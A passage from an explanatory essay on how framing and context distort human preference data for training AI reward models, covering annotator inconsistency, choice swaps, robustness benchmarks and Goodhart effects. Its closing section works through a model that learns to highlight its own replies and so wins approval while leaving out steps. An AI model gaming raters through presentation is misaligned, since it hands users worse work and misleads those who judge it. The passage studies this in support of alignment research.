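We could describe Nadia in the same way, by saying that she has a fixed preference for complete replies but that its salience drops to zero when a reply has a yellow background. The prediction is the same as before, but this description adds the claim that her preference persists. The heat of a stove is a good reason to give closeness more weight, but a yellow background is a poor reason to stop caring about a missing step, unless Nadia believes the color means something. A model could fit both cases equally well, so the developers would still have to decide which changes in salience an AI system should follow.

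*PairPref* (2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's preference only when the context calls for it. Each test keeps the user's standing preference and request the same but describes two situations, one in which the preference should guide the reply and one in which the assistant should set it aside even though it remains valid. A model would fail if it always applied the preference, or if it concluded from the second situation that the user no longer had it.

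Context-sensitive models are also hard to check on real people. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. The model combines eight sets of weights for the relevant criteria, in proportions that depend on the participant's recorded context. Nowak says real preference data has "no answer key", so he first simulated 5.6 million sessions with known preferences and tested whether the model could recover them. It passed all sixteen checks, but he hasn't trained it on real people's answers.

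This kind of test can show that a model finds preferences when they exist in the form it assumes, but not that real people have preferences in that form. I think the complaint about the missing answer key is too broad. If the goal is to predict what people will answer in a given context, developers can check the predictions against people's next answers. They lack an answer key only when they want to interpret the weights as something underlying those answers.

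### Inferring the person from a few examples

Developers often don't have a record of the context, and they can't fit a new model for every user. Some therefore show the reward model a few of a user's past choices and have it predict the next one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models pick up what the user prefers. They swapped the labels on the past choices, so that every chosen reply became the rejected one, without changing the text. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, even though the examples now described someone with the opposite tastes.

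The models did use the examples. In one case, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Their method uses the examples to adjust some of the model's weights, with chosen and rejected replies shifting them in opposite directions. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

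Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone carry too little information for this kind of inference, and add how long the person took. They use the diffusion model, in which evaluation drives a person towards one of two boundaries. If z is 1 when she picks A and −1 when she picks B, and t is her response time in suitable units, then

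r(A) − r(B) = ½ × (average z) / (average t)

A quick choice suggests a stronger preference than a slow one. Sun and colleagues tested whether response times help predict choices, using data from 42 people choosing between risky combinations of snacks. For people unlike those in the training data, and given 16 past choices, adding response times raised prediction accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%.

They say that adapting to a new person from choices alone is impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified model that must decode every new person with one fixed linear rule. Under their own assumptions, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, could recover a new person's weights from enough of her choices. Response times are better seen as a way to learn more from a few choices.

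Response times also depend on the context. The formula assumes that a person starts halfway between the boundaries. If highlighting gives Nadia a head start towards B, she will often pick B quickly, and the model will treat her speed as a measure of how much she prefers it. A few examples from highlighted screens would mislead even a model that learned from them perfectly, because they would show someone who usually picks the incomplete reply.

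## Collecting the comparisons and checking the reward model

Since highlighted screens can mislead even a model that learns perfectly from its data, developers have to look for such problems while they collect the choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this should come before any decision about how to combine people's answers. (Theirs is the annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts.)

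### Four kinds of answer

Annotators' answers can be sorted into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. A constructed preference, as Slovic described it, is one the person forms while answering. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale, or from an annotator who didn't read the reply. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

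One proposal for telling non-attitudes, constructed preferences and careless answering apart is to ask again and count how often the answers match. Repeating the identical question later tests for non-attitudes, asking an equivalent question in other words tests for constructed preferences, and reversing the order of the two replies tests for careless answering. Ratings on a 100-point scale count as matching if they are within 15 points of each other. The proposal also includes checking whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent. None of these checks would catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developers meant "informative".

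Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first test on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same annotator had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

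These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depended heavily on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of reply. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar replies as non-attitudes. But someone who rates a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time, if only her use of the scale changed. Repeating a choice between two replies is a better test of preference than repeating a rating of a single reply.

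### Two phrasings of a dangerous request

The test of rewording used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs, three of which they judged equivalent. For those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

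But the prompts may not have been equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven variants of each starting prompt, graded from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set. Two similar prompts could therefore be variants that the model wrote to differ in harm. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt at 79.6 and the second at 64.7, which suggests that many of them saw a difference.

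Without identical repeats, we also can't tell how many ratings would have moved by 30 points anyway. In another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3), but 22.2% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. The wording didn't shift ratings in one direction, and ordinary wavering could produce the same differences.

### How many verdicts change

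Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendices support smaller figures. They split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and noted whether most of the five rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The reported 18.6% matches only the sum of the two, 28 prompts. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

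The inconsistency score doesn't come from repetition or rewording either. It compares a person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with random sets of her ratings:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

A rater who finds every privacy prompt equally bad gets a lower inconsistency score than one who distinguishes between asking how a school stores grades and asking for pupils' personal details, although the second may be the more careful judge. The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts as more harmful, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. It could also mean that people who condemn whole themes rate more prompts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this score would improve a reward model.

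### Whether a genuine preference has to survive rewording

In the paper's formal model, an annotator prefers one option, prefers the other, or has no preference:

θ ∈ {0, 1, ∅}

If a person has a preference, their answers under any two equivalent conditions should almost always match. But θ doesn't depend on the context, so the model can't represent someone who prefers one reply on their phone and the other on their laptop. That person's answers could be consistent on each device and still fail the test.

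The main text is more permissive. It allows for legitimate differences between contexts and requires agreement only between *equivalent* conditions. If a long reply is harder to read on a phone, the two devices aren't equivalent, and the man's answers don't count against him. Someone still has to decide which conditions are equivalent, which amounts to choosing reference conditions.

Developers can reasonably decide that an assistant shouldn't learn from the effect of a yellow background, but someone whose choices consistently change with the background may still have a genuine preference. The test is sensible if "genuine" means "suitable for training, given our reference conditions", but it wrongly excludes context-relative preferences if "genuine" means "real". Developers can avoid this confusion by checking whether a person's answers are steady within each context before comparing contexts.

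### Showing each pair four times

Ghafouri and colleagues' cheapest plan repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, enough for each person to see at least 15 to 20 repeats, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. A fuller plan adds reworded versions, but normally gives each version to different people. As with the restaurants and the decoy, nobody could then tell which people would have changed their answers.

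Giving one person both versions takes few extra judgements. Suppose Nadia judges 2,000 pairs of replies. From these, developers choose 20 pairs in which reply B leaves out a step and 10 in which the replies are equally good. They show her each pair four times over several weeks, twice on a plain screen and twice with one reply highlighted. The highlighted reply is the same both times, and in the 20 unequal pairs it is B. The repeats add 90 judgements, or 4.5%. Developers record the screen, device, time and instructions with every choice, and let her answer that the replies are equally good or that she can't judge.

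The equally good pairs measure how strongly highlighting attracts her when she has little else to base a choice on. The table shows the chance that two answers to the same unequal pair match, assuming that nobody remembers earlier answers or uses the extra options.

| Person | Both screens plain | Both highlighted | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same fixed answer everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |
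| Has a different fixed answer for each screen | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Nadia, if she wavers on every pair | 68% | 58% | 38% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If Nadia answered at random, her answers would match half the time. Her rate of 38% is lower, which shows that the screen affects her systematically. But 20 repeats are too few to judge a person by. If her true rate of matching on plain screens is 68%, she will still match on 10 or fewer of 20 pairs about 7% of the time.

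### Acting on the result

Suppose Nadia stops responding to missing steps when B is highlighted, goes back to A when the highlighting disappears, and doesn't want to follow the highlighting once she learns it is random. This points to a hidden preference. The developers should train on her plain-screen choices, leave out or convert the others, and remove the highlighting from the software. Excluding Nadia altogether for being inconsistent would discard the choices that best show her preference.

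If her answers are steady on each kind of screen, and she stands by both after seeing them side by side, it is more likely that her preference depends on the context. The developers should then keep all her answers, include the context in the reward model's input, and decide which context matches the one in which people will use the assistant.

A preference is probably missing if a rater's answers waver on every screen and hardly change when somebody improves or spoils one of the replies. The developers should leave these answers out. They then need another basis for choosing which reply the assistant should write, such as accuracy, or they can have it ask the user. Wavering answers that do change with the content can come from a weak preference that is worth learning.

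### A choice that somebody swapped

Asking annotators to explain a choice may not be a reliable way to check it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people each compare 20 pairs of AI replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply the person had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps.

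They may still have had a preference. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons they wrote fitted the reply they had originally chosen, even though they hadn't reported anything wrong. In 21%, the reasons fitted the substituted reply, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either. Language models did the initial coding, and the author checked it by hand. Nobody asked the participants to choose again, and the page showed only one reply, so they may have missed the swap partly because they forgot their choice or weren't paying attention. The experiment does show that a fluent justification is weak evidence of what a person chose, let alone why. Asking the person to choose again later would be a better check.

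The swaps changed what people saw but left the recorded choices intact, so the 91% isn't an error rate for training data. Wu separately studied wrong records by training reward models on data with a random share of the recorded choices reversed. Reversing 30% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the choices were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

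Nadia's choices show why accuracy barely moves. If somebody reverses a random 30% of her plain-screen choices, A's share falls from 80% to

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

A's lead drops from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still comes first, and accuracy depends only on which reply comes first. Errors concentrated on close comparisons do more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the smallest leads, the models learned almost nothing of what they would otherwise have learned.

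### Changing the wording and keeping the content

A reward model therefore needs its own framing experiment, even if its accuracy score is high. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test, in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better. They paraphrased text, added typing errors and changed the formatting. In the original mathematics questions, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut the accuracy of one leading model from over 95% to 73%.

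They also trained a model to ignore such changes. Alongside the usual penalty for missing the human rating, they added a penalty for scoring a reply and its paraphrase differently:

penalty = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of paraphrase)²

A larger α makes consistency matter more. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original comparisons and then on the altered ones.

| Comparisons | Ordinary training | Trained to score paraphrases alike |
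|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, then 78.3% | 90.5%, then 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6%, then 54.1% | 66.4%, then 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, then 75.3% | 78.9%, then 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, then 65.9% | 84.9%, then 69.1% |

The extra penalty made the model more consistent under changes it had not seen in training, but somewhat reduced its accuracy on the original comparisons. On the safety questions, it also made the model less accurate on the altered versions. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a model that gave every reply the same score would be perfectly consistent. Except on the safety questions, the model trained without the penalty did better on paraphrases than on stranger changes. On chat, it lost 5 points under paraphrasing and an average of about 16 under the other alterations.

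Whether a reward model's sensitivity to the frame is an error depends on what the developers want it to predict. A model that ignored the highlighting would be right if they wanted Nadia's choices under reference conditions, but wrong if they wanted her answers in each context.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten reward models on one-token answers. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word, word fragment or symbol) in its vocabulary. They then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst". The scores for "greatest" and "best" were highly correlated in all ten models, so swapping these near-synonyms made little difference.

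Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and the "worst" question, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so one set of scores was not simply the reverse of the other. This is consistent, because a fragment of computer code, for example, is a bad answer to either question. On average, the models' scores separated positive words more finely when the question was positive, and negative words more finely when it was negative. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only which reply is better may leave reward models less able to tell bad replies apart, but they didn't test this by training models on which reply is worse.

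### Changing the content and keeping the wording

The reverse test removes a step from a reply or introduces a false claim, while keeping length, tone and layout as constant as possible. The score should fall. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) build this into training. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites replies to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two replies equally when both are paired with an unrelated question, which teaches it not to favour a reply for its length or style when neither is useful. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

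It assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed qualities. Choosing those qualities is again a choice of reference conditions, made here by a language model. The assumption suits Nadia if the list includes completeness and leaves out background colour. But the man with the phone may have good reasons to want short replies on it, and a reward model that had learned to treat length as irrelevant would fail to capture his preference.

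Training a reward model to predict the recorded answers, however, encourages it to use whatever helps predict them. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra pieces of information about each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. This raised their ability to predict people's choices from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these features are part of a reply's content. Length, though, may matter to people or may only catch their eye, and training to predict the recorded answers doesn't separate the two.

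### When the reply brings its own frame

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start using it as a target. In a simple example, Wu took reward models trained on partly reversed choices and used each to select the highest-scoring reply from up to 64. The selected reply's score rose as the number of replies increased. When half the choices had been reversed, the data held no information about which reply was better, and the selected replies showed no improvement when scored by a model trained on the intact data. The faulty model had partly learned to give longer replies higher scores.

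Framing is also harder to separate from content when people judge an AI system's replies. A surgeon who says "70% survival" frames an operation that exists apart from the description. A chatbot's layout, tone and confidence are part of the reply being judged and also affect how people judge it, so training can change the framing along with the content.

Suppose the language model can highlight its own replies. At first it writes four kinds equally often: complete plain, incomplete plain, complete highlighted and incomplete highlighted. When both replies are plain, Nadia prefers a complete one to an incomplete one 80% of the time. She picks a highlighted reply over a plain one 70% of the time, whatever they contain, and we assume she chooses at random when both are highlighted. Developers collect equal numbers of every comparison and fit one score per kind of reply. The two highlighted kinds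 tie for the highest score, 0.54 above complete plain replies and 1.20 above incomplete plain ones. With β at 5, the formula for ideal training gives the following changes in the language model's replies.

| Kind of reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, highlighted | 25% | 48.3% |
| Incomplete, highlighted | 25% | 48.3% |
| Complete, plain | 25% | 3.3% |
| Incomplete, plain | 25% | 0.1% |

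Nearly half of the replies still leave out a step. If the language model could write only plain replies, the same training would have reduced incomplete ones to about one in a thousand. Highlighting masks Nadia's preference for complete replies, so training no longer rewards completeness. When two replies are equally good, highlighting also mimics a preference, because she picks the highlighted one though she finds it no better. All of this can happen without the language model intending anything.

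Of the four targets, answers as collected are the most exposed to framing effects. The scores in this example are the best available fit to Nadia's answers, but following them still gives her replies she would reject on a plain screen.

Predicting her answers in each context is safer if something outside the reply sets the context, such as whether she is using a phone or a laptop. If developers treat highlighting as a context, the language model can choose the context through what it highlights. The scores also become hard to interpret, because comparisons within each context don't determine how scores from different contexts relate.

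Reference conditions protect better against frames that developers know about. Developers can strip the formatting before Nadia judges the replies, and score only the plain text during training. But they can't remove confidence or flattery as easily, because a reply, like the disease problem, has to be worded somehow. Training can still favour whatever masks Nadia's preference in plain text.

The whole pattern of answers would show that Nadia's approval depends on highlighting, but the developers still need a rule for ranking replies from that pattern. If they average over contexts, they are as exposed as before to replies that win approval through highlighting. They could instead reward a reply only for approval that remains when the highlighting is removed. Even then, training may produce kinds of reply that no annotator has seen, and the predicted pattern for those replies is a guess.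 The developers therefore need to repeat the crossed test on replies from the trained language model, since the original pairs won't contain the frames it has learned to use.
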